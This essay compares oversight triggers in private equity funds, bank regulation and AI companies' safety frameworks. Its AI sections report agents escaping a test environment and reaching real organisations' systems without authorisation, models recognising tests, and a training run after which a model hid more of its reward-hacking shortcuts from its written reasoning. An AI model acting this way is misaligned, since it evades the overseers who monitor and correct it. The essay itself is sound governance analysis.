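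Cash distributions are harder to manipulate. An agreement could require the fund to have returned, say, half of the paid-in money by a certain date, and the investors would know from their own bank accounts whether it had. But funds usually return most of their cash in the second half of their lives, so a good fund and a bad one may both have returned only 20% of the paid-in money after five years. The manager can also speed up payments by selling the best companies too early, or by borrowing against the holdings and distributing the loan.

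| | As reported | After a 15% markdown | After borrowing 12 and paying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money paid in | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Cash paid out | 16 | 16 | 28 |
| Holdings, less debt | 72 | 61.2 | 60 |
| Total value multiple | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| Cash multiple | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Borrowing raises the cash multiple by three-quarters without making the fund any better. A careful drafter would exclude borrowed money from the cash test.

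Whether the right is activated also depends on the benchmark. If shares in similar listed companies fell by 25 percent while this fund fell by 15, the manager did rather well, yet a fixed threshold of 1.0 would still activate the right. A comparison with other funds would avoid that false alarm but would not activate the right if every manager had overpaid in the same boom.

The test date has to be late enough to allow for start-up costs. A fund that calls 10 in its first year and spends 2 on fees has a multiple of 0.8 before anything has gone wrong. But a late test may leave little money to protect. In the example, a halt to new investment could save at most the 20 that the investors have not yet paid in. A cure period helps only if the manager must take a real step to end the breach, such as selling a company above its stated value. Otherwise the manager can end it by raising the valuation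 next quarter.

A sensible response to these problems would be to give investors stronger rights only when the signal is more reliable. A fall below 1.0 on the manager's own figures could trigger an outside valuation, and investors could halt new purchases by majority vote only if that valuation was also low. This would still miss a manager who reports 64 instead of 61.2. Setting the first threshold higher, perhaps at 1.1, would make it harder to avoid a valuation this way, but it would also trigger more valuations of healthy funds.

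### What managers know and investors do not

Managers have a motive to inflate valuations even without a performance trigger, because they raise a new fund every few years and investors look at how the last one is doing. In *How Fair are the Valuations of Private Equity Funds?*, Jenkinson, Sousa and Stucke (2013) studied the holdings of CalPERS, the large Californian public pension fund, and found that managers' valuations were conservative overall but rose while the managers were raising their next fund, then gradually drifted back. In *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2019) also found that some underperforming managers inflated their figures at such times. Those managers mostly failed to raise another fund, which suggests that investors saw through the figures. Investors can refuse to invest again because they distrust a valuation, but they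 have to prove it wrong before they can use rights that depend on a contractual trigger.

The model agreement narrows the gap in knowledge between the manager and investors with routine reports. Investors get unaudited accounts within 45 days of the end of each quarter and audited accounts within 90 days of the end of each year, along with the value and results of every company the fund owns and details of the fund's borrowing. They still rely on the manager's choices about what to estimate and how. The manager also sees pending offers, the companies' own forecasts and problems that have not yet reached the accounts.

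Funds increasingly borrow against their holdings, and ILPA complains that investors often know little about these loans or what they cost. Many fund agreements do not mention such loans, so managers differ over whether to consult investors and what to report. The loan of 12 in the example might therefore surprise the investors who received the cash.

Investors may also know little about one another, which makes it difficult to organize investors with the 50 or 75 percent of the money needed to use a removal right. The model agreement requires the manager to circulate a list of investors every quarter and expressly permits them to discuss the fund. Without such a list, an investor bound by a strict confidentiality clause may be unable to use its voting right in practice.

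Side letters add another kind of inequality. These are separate agreements in which a manager gives one investor special terms, such as a lower fee or extra reports. Some are harmless, such as those that accommodate a public pension fund's legal obligations. But an investor with better information can try to sell its stake before bad news reaches everyone else, or withdraw first if the fund allows withdrawals. Some agreements reduce the problem with a "most favored nation" process, which lets investors see the terms others obtained and choose some of them.

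The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to impose common standards in August 2023. Its rules would have required registered managers to send investors quarterly statements of fees and performance, have their funds audited every year, and get an outside opinion on price when they arranged a sale from one of their funds to another vehicle they managed. They would also have restricted side letters that gave some investors better information or easier exits at the expense of the rest, and required managers to disclose other special terms.

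Managers' trade associations sued, and in June 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down all of the rules. It held that Congress had not given the SEC the power to make them. The court read one of the provisions the agency had relied on as protecting retail customers, not investors in private funds. *Building a Defensible Process* (2026), a guide for managers by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the general anti-fraud rules still apply in full, but that managers lost the clear safe harbors the new rules would have given them.

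ILPA has tried to fill part of the gap with voluntary standards. It updated its reporting template for the first time since 2016, added a performance template, and asked managers to use both from the first quarter of 2026, according to Chief Investment Officer's *ILPA Proposes New Private Equity Reporting Guidelines*. The new reporting template separates out money that goes to the manager or related parties, and the performance template standardizes how firms calculate returns. Mayer Brown reports that ILPA published a disclosure template for continuation funds in January 2026 and proposed updated guidance in June. In these funds, a manager moves a company from an old fund to a new one that it also runs.

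A manager is legally obliged to follow one of these templates only after signing an agreement that requires it, as the model agreement does for fund reports. Investors who lack bargaining power are therefore roughly where they were before 2023. Even the best template standardizes only how valuations are presented, and the valuations remain the manager's estimates.

### Two removals in the Delaware courts

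Many US funds are Delaware partnerships, and disputes about them go to the state's Court of Chancery, where a judge decides without a jury. In the DV Realty case, a manager lost its position because it delivered its accounts late.

Five Chicago public pension funds had invested about $66.5 million in a partnership that bought property in the city. DV Realty, the managing partner, had invested about $3.4 million. The agreement required audited accounts within 120 days of the end of each year. It also allowed investors with more than 75 percent of the limited partners' interests to remove the general partners without cause, if they determined in good faith that removal was necessary for the partnership's best interest.

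The 2008 accounts arrived 173 days late, in October 2009, and the 2009 accounts arrived 313 days late, in March 2011. The 2010 accounts were still missing when the trial began in April 2012. DV Realty explained that several property loans were about to mature, so the auditor would add a "going concern" note, a warning that the business might not be able to continue. It wanted to extend the loans first to get a clean report that would not alarm lenders. The 2009 accounts showed that the general partners had received a $510,837 fee in connection with a property the partnership never bought.

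The investors wrote letters, hired consultants and removed the manager, DV Realty, in January 2012, nearly three years after the first missed deadline. DV Realty argued that their real motive was bad publicity, since a nephew of Chicago's former mayor had helped run the partnership. In the trial judgment, Vice Chancellor Noble (2012) placed the burden of proof on the investors and found that they had met it. He accepted that delaying the audit to avoid the note might have made business sense, but the pension funds honestly believed that getting the accounts on time mattered more. The funds' directors already wanted to remove the manager when they commissioned the consultants' report that recommended it, and the judge saw nothing wrong with that.

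The judge gave much less weight to the failure to maintain the advisory committee. The agreement required three members, but nobody replaced one who resigned in 2007, and the committee later stopped meeting. Several investors had known this for years without complaining, so they could not persuade the judge that it had been a serious concern. A breach of an oversight right can therefore be weaker evidence if investors have neglected that right.

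On appeal, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the removal in *DV Realty Advisors LLC v. Policemen's Annuity and Benefit Fund of Chicago* (2013) and made the test easier for investors. It held that good faith in this agreement was purely subjective, and that the investors would lose only if their decision was so unreasonable that bad faith was the only plausible explanation. The late accounts were enough on their own to justify the removal, so the court did not consider the other complaints.

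The late accounts mattered even though lateness was not a formal trigger for removal. A missed deadline is a useful signal because neither side has to estimate anything. The investors had to prove only that the date had passed and that they honestly thought this justified a change, not that the properties had lost value or that the fee was improper. Delay also hides whatever the accounts contain, so treating lateness itself as a warning reduces the manager's gain from withholding bad news.

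After the removal, the two sides went on litigating over what would happen to DV Realty's own position in the partnership, which the agreement did not clearly explain. The Delaware Supreme Court (2017) settled the question more than five years after the investors had signed the removal.

In the second case, *JER Hudson GP XXI LLC, et al. v. DLE Investors, LP* (Zurn, 2022), an investor alleged misconduct and failed to prove it. The court had to decide whether the investor had validly removed the manager of a fund that financed affordable housing. Investors in such funds mainly want federal tax credits, which they receive over ten years. After fifteen years the property can go to a nonprofit at a below-market price, so that the homes stay affordable.

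DLE Investors held 49 percent of the fund. By 2020 DLE had received its projected credits and had new owners, who wanted either a buyout of DLE's stake or a market-value sale of the property, 108 apartments in Newport News, Virginia. In April 2021 the partnership that owned the property transferred it to a nonprofit for about $4.2 million without consulting the fund's manager. The manager asked a law firm whether to challenge the transfer, and the firm advised against it.

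DLE then sent the manager a notice of default. Under the agreement, DLE could on its own remove the manager for specified causes, including breach of fiduciary duty, after describing the alleged cause in detail and allowing 30 days to cure it. DLE claimed that the manager should have sought the investors' consent and fought the transfer. The manager went to court, and after a two-day trial the judge found that it had breached neither the agreement nor its duties. The transfer had not needed DLE's consent, so DLE had no cause for removal, and the manager stayed.

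DLE also had to pay for the attempt, because the agreement made an investor that removed the manager without valid cause liable for the manager's damages and reasonable legal costs once the judgment was final. Loan agreements seldom charge a party so directly for raising a false alarm. The clause discourages opportunistic claims and probably some honest ones, because an investor with good but incomplete evidence of misconduct risks paying both sides' lawyers. The DV Realty investors faced no such risk when they relied on a vote that did not require cause, but they needed the support of a much larger share of the partnership.

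### The managers' case against broader rights

JER Hudson supports the managers' most persuasive objection, that investors may use oversight powers for purposes unrelated to oversight. Zurn describes similar disputes across the country, in which newcomers buy cheap stakes in housing partnerships after the tax credits have run out and then pressure the manager, for instance by refusing consent to refinancing. An investor who can block a decision can also demand something in return for not blocking it. High voting thresholds and cost-shifting clauses limit this, and managers will accept a broad right more readily if it comes with them.

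Managers also argue that they need time, because a plan to rebuild a company can take five years and look bad for the first three. A manager who could lose the job at any moment may prefer quick sales to better ones. Sellers and lenders also want to know that the fund can call its investors' money when a purchase is due to close. The model agreement partly accommodates these concerns. It lets a halted fund complete binding deals, and a note to its removal clause says that a small or new manager may have one or two years of protection from removal without cause, or keep its fee for 6 to 18 months after such a removal.

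Broader reporting takes work from staff and auditors, which the fund's investors may end up paying for, and it can hurt the companies the fund owns. Public pension funds may have to release documents under public records laws, which could give competitors a company's results or forecasts, and a low valuation might worry its lenders. DV Realty made a similar argument about its audit and lost, but the judge did not call the worry foolish. A manager can address much of this by sending sensitive material to a few people under confidentiality terms, so the objection doesn't require withholding it from everyone.

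The broadest argument is that pension funds and endowments have professionals who can negotiate for them, so neither regulators nor standard forms should dictate the terms. ILPA does not ask anyone to commit to particular terms. But investors compete for places in popular funds, and in 2019 ILPA described record fundraising and rising competition for access as obstacles to agreeing on fair terms. An investor that insists on a stronger removal clause may lose its place to another, as can happen to investors in AI companies. Negotiation will therefore tend to produce the weakest rights in the most popular funds, regardless of how much oversight their managers need.

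## How the US government stepped in at weak banks

A government that is rescuing a bank or insuring its deposits can largely dictate its oversight rights because, unlike a fund's investors, it does not have to compete for a place. In the 2008 rescue, the US Treasury bought shares in hundreds of banks under contracts that gave it more say as a bank missed payments, and it could choose whether to use that say. A 1991 law, by contrast, requires bank regulators to take harsher steps as a bank's capital falls.

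### Observers first, then directors

The Treasury invested almost $205 billion in 707 banks between October 2008 and December 2009 through the Capital Purchase Program, the first and largest part of the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). In return it mostly received preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary shares for dividends. They were to pay 5 percent a year for five years, then 9 percent to encourage repayment. According to *The Legacy of TARP's Bank Bailout Known as the Capital Purchase Program* (2015), a report by TARP's special inspector general, the Treasury chose preferred shares to avoid fears that it was nationalizing banks.

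The indicator was a missed quarterly dividend. Like DV Realty's late accounts, nobody had to estimate it. A missed dividend was not a default, because a bank's board may decide not to pay one. Unpaid dividends generally accumulated, and the bank had to pay them before paying its ordinary shareholders.

According to the Treasury Department's *Frequently Asked Questions Capital Purchase Program (CPP)*, the Treasury might first send an employee to observe board meetings. On the sixth missed payment, it gained a contractual right to nominate up to two directors. That right expired once the bank made the payments its contract required. The directors were private citizens, not government employees. They owed shareholders the same duties as any other director and could not make the bank pay its dividends. SIGTARP calls them "non-voting", a limit that does not appear in the Treasury's document.

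This was much less than a lender gets from a covenant breach, since the Treasury could not demand its money back. Bank regulators could also set off the Treasury's tripwire, because they may forbid a weak bank to pay dividends so that it keeps its capital. One bank president told SIGTARP that this had happened. Still, a bank under such an order was usually in real trouble.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, counts the missed payments by quarter in *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2014).

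| Quarter | Banks missing a payment | Banks in the program | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | 8 | 467 | 2% |
| August 2011 | 159 | 464 | 34% |
| August 2012 | 150 | 300 | 50% |
| November 2013 | 60 | 89 | 67% |

The number peaked in August 2011, but the share kept rising because healthier banks repaid the Treasury and left.

The Treasury used its rights sparingly. In late 2010, when 132 banks had missed the latest payment, it was monitoring board meetings at nearly 20 banks, according to HousingWire's *Obama administration steps up monitoring of banks that miss TARP payments*. Banking Exchange later counted 103 banks that had missed at least six payments, and found that the Treasury had used its right to appoint directors only 15 times. Saigon National Bank, which had missed all 17 of its payments, declined to admit an observer, so sending one apparently required the bank's consent.

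The Treasury gave priority to banks where it had invested more than $25 million, where it thought a new director could contribute, and where it could find suitable people. Banking Exchange's *TARP participants with Treasury-appointed directors on their boards* lists First Banks, which had two appointees and had missed 15 payments on $310 million. It also lists Blue Valley Ban Corp., which had one appointee even though the Treasury had invested only $21.75 million, so the size limit was not strict. Because the Treasury picked the banks this way, it is hard to tell whether the directors helped.

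SIGTARP thought the Treasury should have done much more. In 2011 it recommended that the Treasury appoint directors at banks that had missed six or more payments, and the Treasury rejected its advice to do so at banks in poor financial health. The Treasury said it would act as a passive investor and would not ask regulators for confidential information about the banks. It had been far more active at the largest banks, and had pressed Citigroup to cancel a corporate jet purchase. An inspector general has reason to look for failings, but the count of 15 appointments supports this criticism. In the Treasury's defense, finding two directors for a small bank may not be worth the trouble, and officials worried about seeming to control private companies.

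From March 2012 the Treasury auctioned many of its remaining stakes, usually at a discount. Officials told GAO that the stakes might have lost more value if the Treasury had waited. Of the first 185 banks whose stakes it auctioned, 74 could not make their dividend or interest payments at the time. The buyers, mostly private funds, also acquired the right to appoint directors. SIGTARP writes that this right made banks want to buy out the new holders, so it seems to have influenced banks more once it belonged to someone likely to use it.

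The rise in the dividend to 9 percent was a tripwire triggered by a date, so it took effect without a Treasury decision. Of 72 banks that answered a GAO questionnaire, 37 said the increase was affecting their efforts to leave the program. Some raised new capital, while others said the added cost would make leaving harder.

GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2016) reports that the Treasury had received $226.7 billion by February 2016, almost $22 billion more than it had paid out. Most of that money came from banks that repaid, so the overall profit is weak evidence of how well the right to appoint directors worked. Of the 707 banks, 261 had repaid in full and 32 had gone into bankruptcy or receivership. Sixteen banks remained, and 13 of the 14 that owed dividends were behind by an average of 23 payments. The Treasury had therefore been able to appoint directors at a typical bank in this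 group for more than four years.

### Prompt corrective action

Before 1991, bank regulators also tended to hold back. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, the regulators' efforts had not raised the bank's capital or corrected the underlying causes. GAO noted that the three federal agencies had wide discretion and shared a philosophy of working informally with banks. It concluded that they could and should have acted more strongly in 37 cases, and called for a "tripwire system" that would require prompt and forceful action in response to specific unsafe practices.

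Congress created such a system later that year but tied it mainly to capital. A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its owners if it sold its assets at their recorded values and paid its debts. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to a limit. Under the system, called prompt corrective action, regulators place every bank in one of five categories. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) lists the thresholds that applied at the time, and regulators have since raised some of them.

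| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 risk-based capital | Leverage capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

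Tier 1 capital is mostly tangible equity, which leaves out assets such as goodwill. Total capital adds items such as loan loss reserves. The two risk-based ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, so a safe bond counts for less than a business loan. The leverage ratio divides capital by all assets. A bank has to meet the minimum for all three ratios to count as adequately capitalized. GAO gives the example of a fast-growing bank with risk-based ratios of 9 and 6 percent that is undercapitalized because its leverage ratio is 3.5 percent.

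An adequately capitalized bank already faces limits on deposits it gets through brokers. An undercapitalized bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital. As a bank's capital ratios fall, regulators can impose further requirements, including that it dismiss directors and senior managers. Regulators generally have to close a critically undercapitalized bank within 90 days, unless its main regulator and the FDIC both agree that something else would cost the insurance fund less in the long run and record why. Closure normally leads to receivership, in which the FDIC takes over the bank, sells what it can and pays the insured depositors.

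Regulators also have some discretion. They can move a bank down a category for unsafe practices, though not into the lowest one. Another section of the law lets them act on matters such as management and loan quality, but GAO had found that they made little use of it.

### Whether the rule cut losses

The financial crisis was the rule's first serious test. Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. By the end of that period, 270 of them had failed, 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, 46 had been absorbed or wound up at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 had recovered.

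All 270 failures cost the fund money, although the rule's main purpose was to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7 percent of a bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without ever falling into the three lowest categories, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that going through the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

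That comparison covers only banks that failed. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay well above the thresholds, and the figures leave out any bank that survived for that reason. The officials also said that the 90-day period gives buyers time to study a failing bank and leads to higher bids. The rule may have done more good than the loss figures show, but it did not prevent large losses.

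The main reason was timing, because a bank's capital falls only as it records losses, after its bad loans have already risen. Capital can also fall quickly because it is small relative to the bank's assets. A bank with 100 in assets and 5 in capital that loses 4 on its loans has 1 left, and drops straight from the top category on the leverage test to the bottom one. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less, and 108 of the 270 banks were already in one of the two lowest categories when the process began.

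GAO tested whether other figures would have given earlier warning. In its model, a typical bank had a 2.8 percent chance of failing within a year. A one-standard-deviation increase in the bank's share of bad loans raised that chance to 7.8 percent, and the same increase in how concentrated its lending was in a few sectors raised it to 3.7 percent. As of early 2008, the model estimated an average failure risk of about 20 percent for banks that later failed without triggering the rule, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks.

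Regulators often knew about the trouble anyway. More than 80 percent of the 252 failed banks that GAO checked were on a watch or review list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Enforcement came much later. Not counting actions under the capital rule, half of the 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 received their first enforcement action no more than 180 days before failing. That share fell to about 22 percent for later failures, so regulators could move faster under the same law.

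The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) found that regulators had applied the rule appropriately, and blamed the limits of a capital-based trigger and the suddenness of the downturn. This finding is compatible with GAO's criticism, which was mostly about powers regulators could have used earlier.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 before any of the steps in the capital rule had begun. The bank had put more than half of its assets into bonds, which lost market value as interest rates rose, but its regulatory capital left out most of those losses, so it still ranked as well capitalized. On March 8 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. Customers, most of whose money was above the insurance limit, withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10. The Federal Reserve later concluded that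 its supervisors had seen weaknesses at the bank but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed.

The indicators that GAO tested after 2008 would probably not have caught Silicon Valley Bank either. The bank had few bad loans and relied little on large certificates of deposit, which GAO counted as unstable funding. GAO's model also treated large securities holdings as a sign of safety. Triggers based on a past crisis can miss a later one, which is a serious worry for AI, where nobody has a record of past failures to build triggers from.

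### Should the rule bind the regulator?

An overseer with discretion tends to wait, because closing a bank is public and unpopular and the bank might recover. GAO reports that state regulators often face significant pressure to hold off, and that the rule gives them both the power to close a bank and a set procedure for doing it. A binding rule also makes different agencies act alike. The Treasury had discretion over whether to appoint directors and usually chose not to. Most oversight powers are discretionary, including the European Commission's powers over AI models.

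Waiting can also increase the losses. Suppose a bank with 1 unit of capital left can make a bet with an even chance of gaining or losing 10. The owners gain 10 if it succeeds and lose only 1 if it fails, while the insurance fund and uninsured depositors bear the other 9. The owners will want to take the bet, even though its expected profit is zero. A regulator who gives such a bank another year to recover also gives its owners another year to make bets like this.

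The case against automatic action starts with the indicator, because a binding rule makes every error in it binding too. GAO warns that a tighter trigger could push healthy banks into costly steps to avoid it and use up examiners' time. Some officials and industry representatives also argued that

- investors may refuse to put money into a troubled bank if they expect regulators to close it and wipe out their stake;
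- the rule makes banks build up capital in a downturn, when they should be able to draw it down;
- large banks are more likely than small ones to receive help or extra time, so the rule falls mainly on small banks.

The last point counts against the exceptions as much as against the rule. Citigroup received extra public money and guarantees in 2008 because officials feared what its failure would do to the economy. A rule meant to limit an overseer's discretion is least likely to hold when the company being overseen is most important, and that could also be true of a leading AI developer.

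GAO asked regulators to consider additional triggers that would require early and forceful action, and they generally agreed. Of the 29 specialists it surveyed, 23 wanted the rule modified, though they disagreed about how. Raising the thresholds would be simple, while adding a measure of risk would make the system more complex and more dependent on information from the banks. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) recommended a ratio based on bad assets that depositors could also use as an early warning.

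As with private funds, it seems sensible to reserve stronger steps for more reliable signals. A rise in bad loans could trigger a mandatory inspection, and a later, more reliable signal could trigger mandatory closure, with little room for regulators to delay.

### When the trigger is a market price

If capital ratios fall too late, a regulator could watch the price of a bank's shares or bonds instead. Prices change all day, cost almost nothing to collect and combine the views of many people with money at stake. US bank supervisors already consult them, and some economists have proposed requiring banks to issue a type of debt partly so that supervisors can watch its price. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows that prices are hard to use this way because traders also try to predict what the regulator will do.

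Suppose a bank's shares are worth 40 if the regulator leaves it alone. The regulator wants to step in at any bank worth less than 50, and its help would add 20. If traders expect the help, they will pay 60. But they will also pay 60 for a sounder bank that is worth 60 and needs no help. The regulator sees the same price for both and cannot tell which one to rescue. In general, if θ is the bank's value without help, T the amount the help adds and θ* the level below which the regulator wants to act, the price is

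P = θ + T when θ is below θ*, and P = θ otherwise.

With these numbers, any price between 50 and 70 could belong to either a weak bank or a sound one.

A simple rule such as "step in whenever the price is below 50" doesn't solve the problem. If traders expect the regulator to help the bank worth 40, its price is 60, so the regulator doesn't step in. If they expect no help, its price is 40, so the regulator must step in. Neither expectation can be right, so no price is consistent with the rule. Bond and colleagues prove that a regulator that commits to acting on the price alone must depart from its preferred policy over a range of values at least as wide as the gain from intervening, which is 20 here.

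The regulator can do better with its own information. If the price is 60 and examiners estimate the bank's value at 52 with an error of at most 9, the value must lie between 43 and 61. That rules out 40, so the bank needs no help. If the error could be as large as 15, both 40 and 60 would remain possible. The examiners' largest possible error must be less than half of what the intervention adds, and comfortably less for the regulator to be sure of reading the price correctly. Market prices are therefore most useful to an overseer that already knows a good deal, and cannot replace inspections.

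The problem arises only if intervention raises the price. If the regulator's action would cost shareholders 20, as a forced closure might, the bank worth 40 would trade at 20 and the one worth 60 would still trade at 60. The regulator could then identify the weak bank from its price. There is some evidence that intervention does raise prices. Bond and colleagues cite research finding that the price of weaker banks' debt rose after unexpectedly poor examination ratings, presumably because investors expected regulators to step in.

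They also consider several remedies. The regulator could publish its own estimate, which helps if the estimate is fairly accurate but might make banks less willing to give examiners access. It could track share and bond prices together, which removes some errors but does not make up for poor examiners. The most powerful remedy in the model is a prediction market, where traders buy a contract that pays 1 if the regulator intervenes and nothing otherwise. If the shares trade at 60 and the contract trades near 1, the bank is the weak one. This works no matter how little the regulator knows, as long as everyone can verify whether it intervened.

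The model favors markets by assuming that traders collectively know the bank's true value. In a preliminary draft of *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, Bond and Goldstein (2009) describe a further problem. When the government acts on the price, speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know, so less of their information reaches the price.

Overseers of AI developers would face the same ambiguity if they relied on a company's share price, or on forecasts of whether its models will do harm. A low forecast of harm might mean that a model is safe, or only that forecasters expect someone to step in before it does harm.

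## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI developers have no record of past failures, so they have had to guess which measurable facts would come before a disaster. Most large developers now publish a safety framework, a policy that specifies the safeguards required for particular model capabilities or risks. They base these frameworks mainly on tests of what their models can do.

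### What could serve as a warning

An overseer of an AI developer could watch at least five things.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Who holds the data | When it gives a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Give the model tasks in, say, biology or hacking and see how far it gets | The company, and any outside testers it admits | Before release, if the tests are hard enough |
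| Training compute | Count the arithmetic operations used to train the model | The company, and often the owner of the data center | Before training starts |
| Incidents | Record cases of harm, or of models acting without permission | The company first, sometimes victims or users | After the event, sometimes by months |
| Security breaches | Check access logs and look for stolen files | The company, and the intruder | After the event, if anyone notices |
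| Share of AI research done by AI | Track who does the work and how fast progress is | The company | Possibly after progress has already sped up |

Compute thresholds are the easiest to check. A company that runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, can calculate in advance that it will use about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. But compute is a crude measure of danger. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), developers use three times as much compute in a year and also get three times as much out of each unit, so the effective gain is ninefold. A compute threshold would reflect only the threefold increase in the amount used.

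Incidents and breaches are hard evidence, but they come late. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AI agents got out of a test environment at OpenAI in 2026, engineers saw unauthorized traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

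Test results can give a warning before anyone is harmed, but an easy test can only show that a model is unlikely to be dangerous. Suppose guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon requires, among much else, answering textbook questions about pathogens. A model that fails the questions is very unlikely to be dangerous in this way, but one that answers them all may or may not be. The same logic appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026).

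Once models pass every easy test, a company has to rely on harder tests and on judgment. In a February 2026 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for automated AI research. It added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

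Models may also behave differently if they recognize a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon* reviews Google's safety report on the model, which Google announced in October 2026. Argon was much more aware of being tested than earlier models, and the evidence on how much this affected the results was mixed.

The share of research done by AI matters because AI that speeds up its own development could make the other dangers arrive sooner. One threshold in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies once Google has used a model to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past, so it can be crossed only after the acceleration has begun. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans stayed involved.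 An outsider could not check either finding without access to Google's internal records.

### An indicator spoiled by training

Developers also read a model's written reasoning, because it may reveal that the model is taking a shortcut, such as earning a good score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that made this reasoning less reliable for detecting shortcuts. Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too.

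Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but that figure overstates any real improvement in the model's behavior. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, so someone relying on the written reasoning would have missed more than a third of shortcuts after the change.

The penalty made the indicator look better, much as adjusting its accounts can keep a borrower within a covenant, though nobody at Google intended this. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. An outside overseer could not tell from the 61 percent fall alone whether the model had improved or had stopped mentioning its shortcuts. The overseer would also need to know how the company trained the model, so a right to see test results would have to come with a right to inspect training records.

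### Tripwire capabilities

The idea of tying safeguards to test results dates from 2023. OpenAI credits METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with first proposing it, and Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind that September. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) called the dangerous abilities that would trigger safeguards "tripwire capabilities" and tried to work out where to set the thresholds. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, noted that the companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them.

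The commitments take an if-then form. If a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or development if necessary. Karnofsky proposed five conditions for a good tripwire:

- The capability could plausibly lead to harm beyond the risks society already faces.
- The safeguards are hard to build, since a company could simply adopt easy ones at once.
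- The potential damage is very high, meaning a real chance of more than 100 billion dollars in losses or a substantial chance of more than 10 billion.
- The description is precise enough to design a test around.
- The capability might appear fairly soon.

Under the third condition, safeguards should in principle prevent more expected damage than they cost, including losses from delaying useful products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected damage is then $1 billion a year, and safeguards that halve the risk are worth up to $500 million a year. The probability is hard to estimate, and Karnofsky accepts that judgment calls will always play a large role.

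Karnofsky settled on six candidate tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a nonexpert on making and releasing a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and helping a moderately resourced state deploy far more damaging weapons. Two concern hacking: greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations, and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws. The other two are making professional persuasion far more effective per dollar, and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

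For each tripwire capability, Karnofsky wanted a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For example, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. A model that succeeded might still not be dangerous in the real world, but no practical test could show that, so the company should act as if the threat were real. Teams could then design tests that are easier to run and that measure skills the limit eval requires. Failing one of those would be good evidence of safety. This makes it clearer what a test result means, but Karnofsky deliberately left enforcement, transparency and accountability for others to address.

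### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic uses four thresholds. A model reaches one of them if it can

- significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons;
- stand in for the scarce experts needed to make new ones;
- plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems;
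- fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and, separately, its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two can differ a lot. At the second threshold, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones and extend them to more uses. Its recommendation for the industry would probably require security against well-resourced attackers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own.

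Whether Anthropic's research threshold is crossed can depend heavily on its wording. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also count a doubling in the rate of progress, if automation were plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, so ninefold progress a year would become 81-fold. In July Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count under this second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because a steady trend may continue. So AI could do a large share of the research without triggering the second test if something else, such as a shortage of chips, slowed progress by a similar amount.

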